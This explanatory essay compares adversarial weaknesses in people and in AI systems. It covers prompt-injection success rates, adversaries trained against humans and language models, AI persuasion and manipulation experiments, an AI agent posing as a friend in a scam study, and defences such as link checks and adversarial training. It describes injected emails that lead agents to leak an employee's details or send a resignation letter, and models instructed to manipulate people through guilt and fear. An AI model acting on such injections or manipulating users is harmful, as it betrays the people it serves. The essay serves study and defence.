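Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. Some cards from 2026 list how often prompt injections succeed after one attempt and after many. The table compares some of these rates with those the formula above predicts from the first-attempt rate alone. It also includes a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

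| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's success rate in every row, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If a model falls for an attack 10 per cent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is 5 per cent. From that average, the formula predicts 99 per cent success after 100 attempts, but the actual rate is about 50 per cent because the attack never works in the second half. The formula therefore overstates the danger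 of repetition for a model that resists attack much better in some scenarios than in others, and an attacker may do better to look for a weak scenario than to keep trying in a strong one.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent, even with safeguards switched on. By July 2026, the rates for the best models were much lower. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, less often than an attacker with a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Being able to retry against a target that doesn't remember earlier attempts helps an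 attacker little if the attacks keep failing.

Published results on attacks measure different things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one does. If an attacker makes 10 attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in each of 20, the first rate is 2 per cent and the second is 20 per cent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 instead gave a score for resistance to known attacks. That score doesn't measure resistance to new attacks, which a real attacker will look for when the known ones fail.

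### Training an adversary against people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried to give an attacker of people some of the advantages that attackers of models have. They trained an adversary program to steer people's choices in simple games. Training it directly on people would have taken far too many games, so they first recorded people playing and trained a small neural network to predict each next choice. The adversary then practised against this network as often as it needed before facing new human players. In two of the three games, the network also followed each new player's choices and supplied the adversary with predictions of the next one.

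In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, and it tried to make players favour one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but a reward counted towards the 25 even if the player chose the other square and never saw it. The adversary first rewarded the target until the player settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that might be expected from equal numbers of rewards.

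The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and it had no information about how the individual player was doing. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, and players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

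In the third game, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, narrowed the gap, so the method isn't limited to harmful aims.

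The 70 per cent may not be a human adversarial example, because the players of the first game may not have made a mistake. They saw one square rewarded and the other not, and they chose the rewarded one. Anyone who controls all of a person's evidence can steer a sensible person. The extra errors in the second game were the smallest of the three effects, but they are better evidence of a weakness, because the players knew the right response to every shape and sometimes gave the wrong one.

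The adversary depended on a good imitation of its victims. It achieved 76.4 per cent in the first game against the network that imitated people, somewhat more than against people themselves. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm achieved only 58.1 per cent against that network, and the adversary trained against the network did about as badly against the algorithm, at 55.2 per cent. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted even smaller networks to people's choices in such games. The fits showed that the adversary in the first game mainly changed how people reacted to missing rewards. They also showed that a person's normal pattern of choices partly predicted how far the adversary could shift it, so an attacker could use such predictions to pick out the easiest victims.

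### The same adversary against language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated the method with four language models as the players. They had the models choose between two planets in search of gold coins, trained a separate imitation and adversary for each model, and kept the limit of 25 rewards per option. The study allows a rare comparison in which the attacker has roughly equal access to humans and models.

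Three of the models were easier to steer than people. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 chose the target in 93 to 95 per cent of trials, while GPT-3.5 chose it in 68 per cent, close to the 70 per cent for people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had strongly favoured the other planet before the adversary intervened, so the adversary changed their choices more than these figures suggest. The reason the three models were easier to steer seems to be that they settled on a planet soon after it gave a reward and hardly ever left it, even after a run of failures, whereas people kept trying the alternative.

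In the investment game, most of the models did better than people against the selfish adversary. It earned 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, but it earned less than its opponent when it played GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 trusted so little that they seldom invested more than half of their money. They therefore earned little even with the fair adversary, while people and the fair adversary both did well. These models are old, and newer ones may play differently. But when the attacker had similar access to both, people weren't consistently harder to exploit than the models, because the result depended on whether players lost by being stubborn or by being trusting.

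### Looking for words that people mishear

Psychologists have long collected illusions, usually as isolated curiosities. Computer scientists, by contrast, ask how many ordinary inputs an attacker could turn into adversarial examples. Guan and Valiant (2019) asked this about human hearing in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*.

Guan and Valiant used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. Someone who hears "baa" while watching a mouth form "vaa" may hear "vaa" or "gaa", even after learning how the trick works. They first tested pairs of sounds and lip movements on ten people and listed the combinations that worked. They then drew 200 common English words at random from old novels, weighted by how often each occurs. For the 147 words that contained a vulnerable sound, they dubbed the audio over a video of somebody mouthing a slightly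 different word.

Twenty new listeners misheard 24.8 per cent of those words with the video and 10.0 per cent with the sound alone. The video raised the error rate by more than 30 per cent above the audio-only level for 17 per cent of all 200 words. The effect persisted in whole sentences, which give listeners more context. Online participants heard 32 short sentences from *Little Women* that the researchers expected to be vulnerable, and made mistakes 32.8 per cent of the time with the false video and 13.4 per cent with the original. Some heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates".

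Guan and Valiant say this isn't strictly the human version of an adversarial example. A classic adversarial image is almost identical to an ordinary photograph, but a video in which the lips and the voice disagree is unlike anything people normally meet. Watching lips also helps people understand speech in a noisy room, so the listeners were using a normally reliable source that somebody had forged. Still, the table Guan and Valiant built from ten people's answers worked on other people and on new words, which is a form of transfer between people.

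They also looked for more recordings like one from 2018 that about half of listeners hear as "Laurel" and the rest as "Yanny". They selected the 50 words, out of 5,000, whose mix of high and low frequencies most resembled that of "Laurel", then slowed the recordings down and weakened the low frequencies. They tried the five most promising on 15 people, and all five divided the listeners. One clip of "worlds" sounded like "worlds" to five people, "yikes" or something close to it to four, and "nights" or "lights" to six.

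Chandra and colleagues made this search more systematic by training a network to compress recordings of single words, then looking for words whose compressed form changed most as the recording slowed down. They found 11 convincing cases among 200 candidates, compared with about four expected from random sampling, and estimated that such clips exist for at least 2 per cent of common English words. The network was a crude model of human hearing, and the slowing was easy to notice. Even so, about eight hours of training on a rented computer and the answers of several hundred online workers were enough to show that a famous curiosity belonged to a wider class of examples.

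### A chess engine tuned to beat people

The chess engine LeelaQueenOdds starts the game without its queen, the most powerful piece. An engine that assumed perfect replies would evaluate that position as lost. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, the engine's developers tuned it to choose the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and to avoid exchanging pieces unless it has to. One participant reports that in tests against programs trained on human games, such engines did far better than normal ones at the same handicap.

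The *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, an online reading list, includes an account by Järviniemi (2026) of games against this engine. Järviniemi is a strong amateur, rated about 2100 in fast games on the website Lichess. With one minute per side and one extra second per move, Järviniemi needed more than 50 games to win one. With three minutes and two extra seconds, the games were competitive. Järviniemi felt the engine strike at weak spots without being able to do much about it, and found the games addictive because each defeat seemed to come down to one silly mistake.

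For comparison, Järviniemi beat Stockfish 16, one of the strongest ordinary engines, at the first attempt when it started without a rook, which is a smaller handicap than starting without a queen. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one player and only a single game against Stockfish, but it fits the idea that the engine playing without a queen wins by exploiting how people go wrong and not just by general skill.

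Human players, however, can remember their defeats and adapt. Another account on Lichess describes a first encounter with the engine that felt like playing against God. The writer then found that it helped to stay calm, keep the position simple, protect the king and exchange pieces, and after several late nights won even a one-minute game.

### The weakness in Go programs

In the board game Go, by contrast, the same kind of search has let a weak player beat a very strong program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. The adversary had grey-box access, which meant it could play any number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and see how that copy would respond to any position, but couldn't use KataGo's internal numbers to calculate its moves.

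The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo badly misjudges the safety of such rings. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against the 2022 version, although its training used less than 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. It could win even when KataGo considered ten million positions per move. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a good human player, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

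Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already started training it on ring positions, and the resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developers added examples of the new attack to the training, but another variant won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move.

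The second defence put an adversary and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries. A newly trained adversary still won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, although its training had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 positions, so the defence made attacks harder. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds had won 42 per cent of games even at about 65,000 positions.

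For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. The resulting program lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained adversary, so the original network design cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training, in which a program plays almost entirely against itself and may never meet an opponent that tries to surround the ring.

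The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, while finding new attacks to train on took many more. An attacker who can keep practising on the defended program therefore has the advantage. As one direction for future work, they propose a program that changes while the attacker is still learning, which would remove some of that advantage.

People don't seem to need thousands of examples to learn to defend against the ring attack. A good player can explain it to a beginner, who can then defend against it, and people handle the variants that keep defeating the programs about as easily. The attacker's access explains how Wang and colleagues found the weakness, but not why the programs lose to a slightly different ring after training on so many others.

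### How much of the gap disappears?

The effect of access is clearest where a better search method made people seem easier to fool, even though human eyesight hadn't changed. Images altered using ordinary networks had shifted people's answers only slightly. Gaziv and colleagues changed most answers by using a robust network as a stand-in for human vision when searching for effective alterations. People were still somewhat harder to fool than a comparable robust network.

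Even that difference may be exaggerated, as in the monkey experiments, because an attack built on an imperfect imitation loses some of its power on the real target. This happened to the adversary in the game with the two squares. The FAR.AI essay raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can see inside the brain well enough. A chatbot that talks to millions of people could collect far more practice data than any of these researchers had.

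The size of the gap is uncertain, but that isn't evidence that there is no gap. None of these searches found a change too small for people to notice that makes them confidently misname a clear photograph, whereas attackers can find changes that small that make an ordinary network do so in moments. The human weaknesses found in these searches mostly involved forged evidence, visible changes or very little time.

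Access probably explains much of the difference between people and neural networks in how easily an attacker can find a weakness and how often they can reuse it. It explains less of the difference in how the target adapts afterwards. The chess player who lost for several nights came back with a general plan for winning, while KataGo's successors learned to stop one kind of ring but lost to another kind.

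## Could a message do to a person what an adversarial input does to a model?

In the most striking adversarial images, a tiny change that means nothing to a person completely changes a network's answer. The human equivalent would be a short message that gives its reader no good reason to change their mind but changes it anyway. The experiments on human perception and choice have found no such message. Some AI researchers still worry that a capable enough AI system could find some, possibly by accident.

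### Values outside their usual range

In two online posts in 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, compared human values to learned systems, which tend to fail on adversarial inputs and in situations unlike those they learned from. Evolution and upbringing formed human values in a narrow range of situations, so Dai saw no reason to expect those values to be reliable outside it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the posts in the Alignment Newsletter.

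In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved a species of apparently conscious creatures. The player has to decide whether it is permissible to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the game is saved first or if identical creatures live on in other copies. Gut feelings may be unreliable here because they developed in a world without such creatures. Leaving the game on just in case isn't safe, because if the creatures don't matter, it wastes resources that could do good elsewhere.

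Dai's argument applies even without an attacker. If an AI system searches for what a person will like best, the option it finds may rank highest because the person has misjudged it. Suppose a thousand pastimes are equally good for someone, and the person's errors in rating them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The pastime with the highest rating will typically be overrated by about 3 points. A wider search finds bigger errors, since the highest-rated of a million such pastimes will typically be overrated by nearly 5 points.

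Dai had in mind games and social media far more addictive than today's, and power that arrives too quickly for people's moral development to keep up. An AI system might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even when someone sincerely asks for its help.

It is also easier to train an AI system for deliberate manipulation than for defence against it. An attacker can easily check whether the target has started to agree, and can train the system to produce that agreement. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to turn that into a training goal.

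### Gut feelings and explicit reasoning

Few of the people who replied online denied that humans have such weaknesses. One commenter pointed out that researchers had long discussed them under other names, such as the corrupting effect of power and superstimuli (exaggerated versions of things people naturally want). This commenter thought it could be productive to look in people for each known failure of machine learning. Another saw less value in the parallel because the possible solutions for people look so different from those for software.

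Dai's claim was stronger, however. Software usually works and has bugs in rare cases, whereas Dai suspected that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly outside it.

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. People's quick intuitions may be badly wrong in unfamiliar settings, but people can also reason explicitly, which should help them notice that something is odd. Shah agreed that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, such as persuasive but wrong arguments. But explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, while image networks fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on.

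Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning. If a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, they argued, the gut feeling that this is wrong is a better guide than the theory. Dai replied that instinct and reasoning check each other but can both err in the same direction. A safeguard that usually works against other people might also fail against a much more powerful search.

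Shah's point is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone doesn't ruin human judgement, but weaker evidence that judgement would survive a deliberate search for inputs that defeat it. A network can cope with heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller perturbation found by such a search. Modern life would look strange to a Stone Age hunter, but apart from things like advertising and social media, little of it comes from a search for human weaknesses.

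It is also hard to say what would count as a mistake. One commenter asked how a person's values could give a wrong answer when those values are the standard for judging answers. It is similarly hard to call it a mistake to see a cat in an altered photograph if everybody sees one. Dai had no formal answer but argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. For example, a preference created by a cosmic ray striking someone's brain would deserve less weight than one the person learned in childhood or can defend with reasons.

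### Two statements of the fear

In the short talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) said that a major personal fear about AI was the targeted manipulation of people. Sohl-Dickstein sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours, even though it only rearranges existing posts, and said "I wouldn't stand a chance" against video, sound and text generated live for one person's brain.

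Sohl-Dickstein helped run the experiments in which people compared two altered versions of one photograph, and offered them as a reason to take the fear seriously. The smallest alterations shifted people's choices by only 2 to 3 per cent. When Sohl-Dickstein showed a pair of pictures to the audience, about 50 per cent more hands went up for the predicted picture, which gave it roughly 60 per cent of the votes. But this test used only one pair, and people could see one another's hands. A slight bias like this is much weaker than the effect of an irresistible advertisement would be.

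Scott Alexander's short story "Sort by Controversial", also from 2018, imagines a verbal version. Programmers train a language model to write the most controversial posts possible, and it produces statements that seem obviously true to some readers and obviously false to others, so each side decides the other must be stupid or wicked. One of the statements tears the company apart. The story is fiction and doesn't show that such statements exist, but it describes the feared attack precisely, as a single sentence that does all the damage without anyone having to lie.

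A message that depended on its exact wording would stop working as soon as somebody retold it carelessly. Messages that spread by word of mouth are therefore more likely to have an appeal that survives rewording, such as a grievance or a promise. This limit offers less protection online, where people can copy and paste the exact words.

### Hidden flaws or shared features?

The image experiments may not support Sohl-Dickstein's fear that a brain, because it is a huge network of neurons, must contain hidden flaws that a clever search could exploit. Brains and image networks have very different structures, so if the same altered picture affects both, the cause is probably something that any system good at recognising objects has to pick up, such as features that real cats have. The perturbations that affected people most came from robust networks, and may simply have amounted to drawing one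 animal on top of another.

This objection weakens the evidence for the fear more than the fear itself. Crawford and colleagues found attacks that exploited accidental flaws in one network and failed on others trained in the same way. If brains also have flaws peculiar to each individual, experimenters who use networks to design their images will miss them, because attacks on such flaws don't transfer.

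Dai suggested cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases in which people had already exploited such weaknesses in others. However, a cult works on its members for months or years. It responds to what they do, rewards them for small steps, and controls much of what they see and hear. Its recruiters need only simple instructions, whereas an adversarial image depends on precise changes to thousands of pixels. Addictive games and websites also work through repeated rewards. These cases show that people can acquire beliefs and habits that harm them, but they are poor evidence that a single input could have that effect.

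### How far a conversation moves people

Recent experiments with chatbots fall somewhere between a single message and a cult. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition.

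GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, so the text alone must have moved people by about 7 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

Models persuaded people mainly with information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's own moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the psychological strategies did worse than this basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

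Many of these claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of methods, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. But falsehood doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

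So these conversations had little in common with an adversarial image. They took several minutes, gave people apparent reasons, and moved the average opinion only part of the way. People who change their minds because of a false statistic make the same mistake as people who believe a forged document, and they could correct it by checking.

Other experiments found effects of similar or smaller size. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes a study of more than 2,000 Americans, published in *Nature* in December 2025. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of earlier political advertisements. One of the researchers told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. *AI chatbots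 can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chatbots gave less reliable facts when supporting right-wing positions.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than people, at least in some formats. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots discussing immigration had an average effect of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer objections, so part of the difference may come from conversation itself. A fairer test would let the human advocate talk to each participant for as long as the chatbot did.

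### Searching for the most persuasive reply

None of this would surprise Dai or Sohl-Dickstein, who feared what a powerful search might find, not ordinary arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a modest search. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. In new conversations, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and they used the predictor to choose one. This method uses a model in place of a person to find what works, as did Dezfouli and colleagues, whose adversary was trained against a model that imitated its targets.

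The search added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but only 0.6 points on average for commercial models. One small downloadable model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The replies chosen from the downloadable models also contained more factual claims, so the search seems to have made more use of a familiar method of persuasion rather than found a new one.

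The search could hardly have found a strange way to persuade people, though, because it chose among a dozen or so sensible replies, whereas an attack on an image network can adjust every pixel. The result shows that a limited search makes ordinary persuasion somewhat stronger, but it is little evidence of what a search through millions of unusual messages could find.

Tailoring messages to individuals, the part of the fear that Sohl-Dickstein stressed, has made them only slightly more persuasive so far. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' own explanations of their views, and in some versions also their age, gender and political leanings. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by less than 1 point with every method. But nine facts and a paragraph of opinion reveal much less about a person than a full history of their online activity would. Larger models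 were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, and today's strongest models are well beyond the ones in this experiment.

### Do manipulative tactics help?

If people had hidden weak spots, we might expect tactics that bypass reasoning to work better than arguments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with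 one-sided information.

When the model was told to manipulate people in discussions of public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on several measures, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the two. On other topics, the version told to manipulate sometimes had more influence than the other, strengthening more people's existing views about investments and reversing more people's preferences about supplements.

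People moved towards the model's position less often in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it spoke ill of some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

The participants also took actions that seemed to have real consequences, such as investing part of a bonus payment. Both versions of the model increased these investments compared with the cards. But in the supplement task, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The researchers had presented the cards as reviews from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing. If the human mind had a weakness that any clever message could exploit, the results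 should have been more consistent.

### Seven days with a false friend

Persuasion over several days can affect people more personally. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text message for weeks, then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside such operations, many of whom had been trafficked. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and winning their trust. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day.

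The researchers then tested how well a language model could do this work alone. They told participants they would message two people for seven days in a study of online relationships. One partner was really an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its software broke long messages into short ones, added typing errors and waited before replying. Both partners followed a plan based on real scams but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

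Participants trusted the AI agent more than they trusted the human partners (p = 0.007), and one called it "a very good listener". They sent the agent at least 70 per cent of their messages. It persuaded 46 per cent of them to install its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners.

The researchers analysed only 22 people, so these percentages amount to about ten people who obeyed the agent and four who obeyed the human partner. How likely chance is to produce such a large difference depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who obeyed the human partner also obeyed the agent, it would happen about 3 times in 100. If only three of them did, it would happen about 7 times in 100. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may just have found the productivity tool more useful.

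The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. A professional might have done better, and so might a newer model. Agreeing to install a harmless app during a study is also much easier than agreeing to hand over one's savings. In the scams that insiders described, senior human specialists still took over when it was time to get the money.

Even if the result holds up, the agent seems to have won trust through attention, patience and frequent messages, as a human con artist would, and not through anything resembling an adversarial input. Hardly any single message in such a relationship looks harmful, and three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. The danger is that software could give this attention to thousands of people at once and keep it up indefinitely.

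### What an average can hide

Most of these experiments report averages, which could hide something closer to an adversarial effect. An average shift of 9 points might mean that everybody moved 9 points, or that one person in ten moved 90 and the others didn't move. If a message moved one person in a thousand by the full 100 points, an attacker could send it to a million people and move about a thousand of them. The average would rise by only 0.1 points, which would be hard to detect even in a large experiment.

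Experimenters could look for such effects by finding the few participants who changed their minds completely and showing the same message to similar people. They could then test a careful paraphrase that keeps the same claims. An ordinary argument should remain mostly as persuasive, because its effect comes from those claims. The paraphrase should lose most of the effect if the original message worked like an adversarial perturbation.

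The link between factual claims and persuasion suggests that most of the effects found so far would survive this test. But researchers can ethically search only for mild influences on harmless choices. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, ruled out causing real harm to their participants. The published experiments are therefore better evidence about how AI systems persuade people now than about the worst message an unscrupulous person could find.

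## Do defences that work for people work for machines?

Shops expect some lies to fool their refund clerks, so they limit how much a clerk can refund without approval. This keeps the loss from each lie small. In March 2026, OpenAI explained its defences for AI agents by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who acts for an employer but constantly hears from outsiders, some of whom lie or make threats to get refunds. OpenAI assumes that some will succeed, and advises developers to ask what controls a human worker would need in the agent's place.

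### Limits on the cost of a mistake

In OpenAI's example, ordinary software caps the refunds, so the agent cannot exceed the limit whatever story a customer tells it. Suppose 1,000 people each make a false claim for 400 pounds, and the agent approves 3 per cent of them. The shop loses 30 × 400 = 12,000 pounds. With a cap of 50 pounds per refund, it loses 30 × 50 = 1,500 pounds, although the agent is as easy to fool as before. However, the cap means that honest customers with large claims have to wait for a supervisor. The shop also needs a limit on the total it refunds in a day, because dishonest customers can keep coming back.

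A cap works less well for secrets, because one leaked password may do all the harm. To protect secrets, OpenAI checks what the agent is about to send. Its engineers look for two things an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An email from a stranger is a source, and opening a link can be a sink. An agent that reads email can't avoid that source, but the engineers can still add a check before it opens a link.

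### One attack, step by step

In OpenAI's example, a fake meeting follow-up asks the assistant to send an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. This example shows where each defence could act.

1. The user asks ChatGPT to research the day's emails. The agent opens the attacker's message along with the rest, as it must to do the job.
2. A filter may scan the message for signs of an attack. According to OpenAI, such filters don't usually catch attacks as well developed as this one.
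3. The agent either refuses or complies. OpenAI reports that its agents refuse in most of the cases it knows of, but this email succeeded in half of the tests.
4. An agent that complies finds the employee's details and adds them to a web address on the attacker's site. Opening the address would deliver them, because websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request.
5. Before the agent opens the address, separate software looks it up in a list of public web addresses. If the address isn't there, ChatGPT either tells the agent to find another way or shows the user what it would send and asks for approval.

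According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a crawler compiles the list by scanning public pages, as a search engine does, without access to anybody's conversations. An address that contains this employee's details therefore shouldn't be on it. OpenAI hasn't published a test of this email against the finished design, but by its description the attack should fail at the fifth step. The filter at the second step fails because it can't determine whether the meeting took place or whether the compliance system exists, but the software at the fifth step doesn't need that information.

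The link check guards only against unnoticed leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack the check wouldn't have caught. An email planted in a user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. No secret went to a stranger, and a cap on payments wouldn't have helped either. The obvious remaining safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before sending an email.

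Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar design. Google says no detector catches every injection attempt, so fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Gemini must also get explicit confirmation before taking high-impact actions.

### Training employees

Companies also try to make their employees harder to fool. Many send fake phishing emails (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender) and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

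In the most informative trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation for eight months. They randomly divided the employees into five groups. Four groups received different kinds of lesson after clicking on a simulated phishing email, while the fifth saw only an error page. Averaged over ten emails, 13.8 per cent of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more. In the untrained group, 1.6 per cent clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31.0 per cent on one about holiday policy.

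*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant benefit among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, either from lectures alone or from lectures with exercises. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, and chance alone could move the click rate of a group that size by nearly 3 percentage points in either direction. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at the healthcare organisation, so the two trials' results conflict less than they appear to.

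*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Over a year of training, the failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. The researchers conceded that they hadn't ruled out every other cause. Click rates depend heavily on the email, so a fall over time is weaker evidence than a difference between trained and untrained people who receive the same messages.

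Psychologists have tried something similar against misinformation, called inoculation. They show people a mild example of a manipulative technique, such as scapegoating, and explain how it works so that they will recognise it later. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported in 2022 that short videos of this kind, shown as YouTube advertisements, improved recognition of the techniques by about 5 per cent on average in a field test with 22,632 users. The test measured whether people could name a technique, not what they later believed or shared.

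It is also not entirely clear what inoculation teaches. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, rather than better at telling true headlines from false ones. A clerk who learned the same lesson would refuse more honest customers as well as more fraudsters.

### Training models on attacks

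Adversarial training has larger effects on language models, at least on attacks that resemble those used in the training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with answers that ignored the injection and did what the user asked, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The researchers then tested the model with old injections designed for Gemini 2.0 and new ones developed against Gemini 2.5. The training had included an email tool but not a calendar tool, so they could check whether the resistance carried over to the calendar tool.

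The table shows the results alongside those of the healthcare trial. For the new injections, it gives the method that worked best against Gemini 2.5.

| Who or what received the training | Test | Attack success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare employees | ten fake phishing emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini | old injections | 92% | 18% |
| Gemini | new injections, email tool | 99.8% | 53.6% |
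| Gemini | new injections, calendar tool | 100% | 94.6% |

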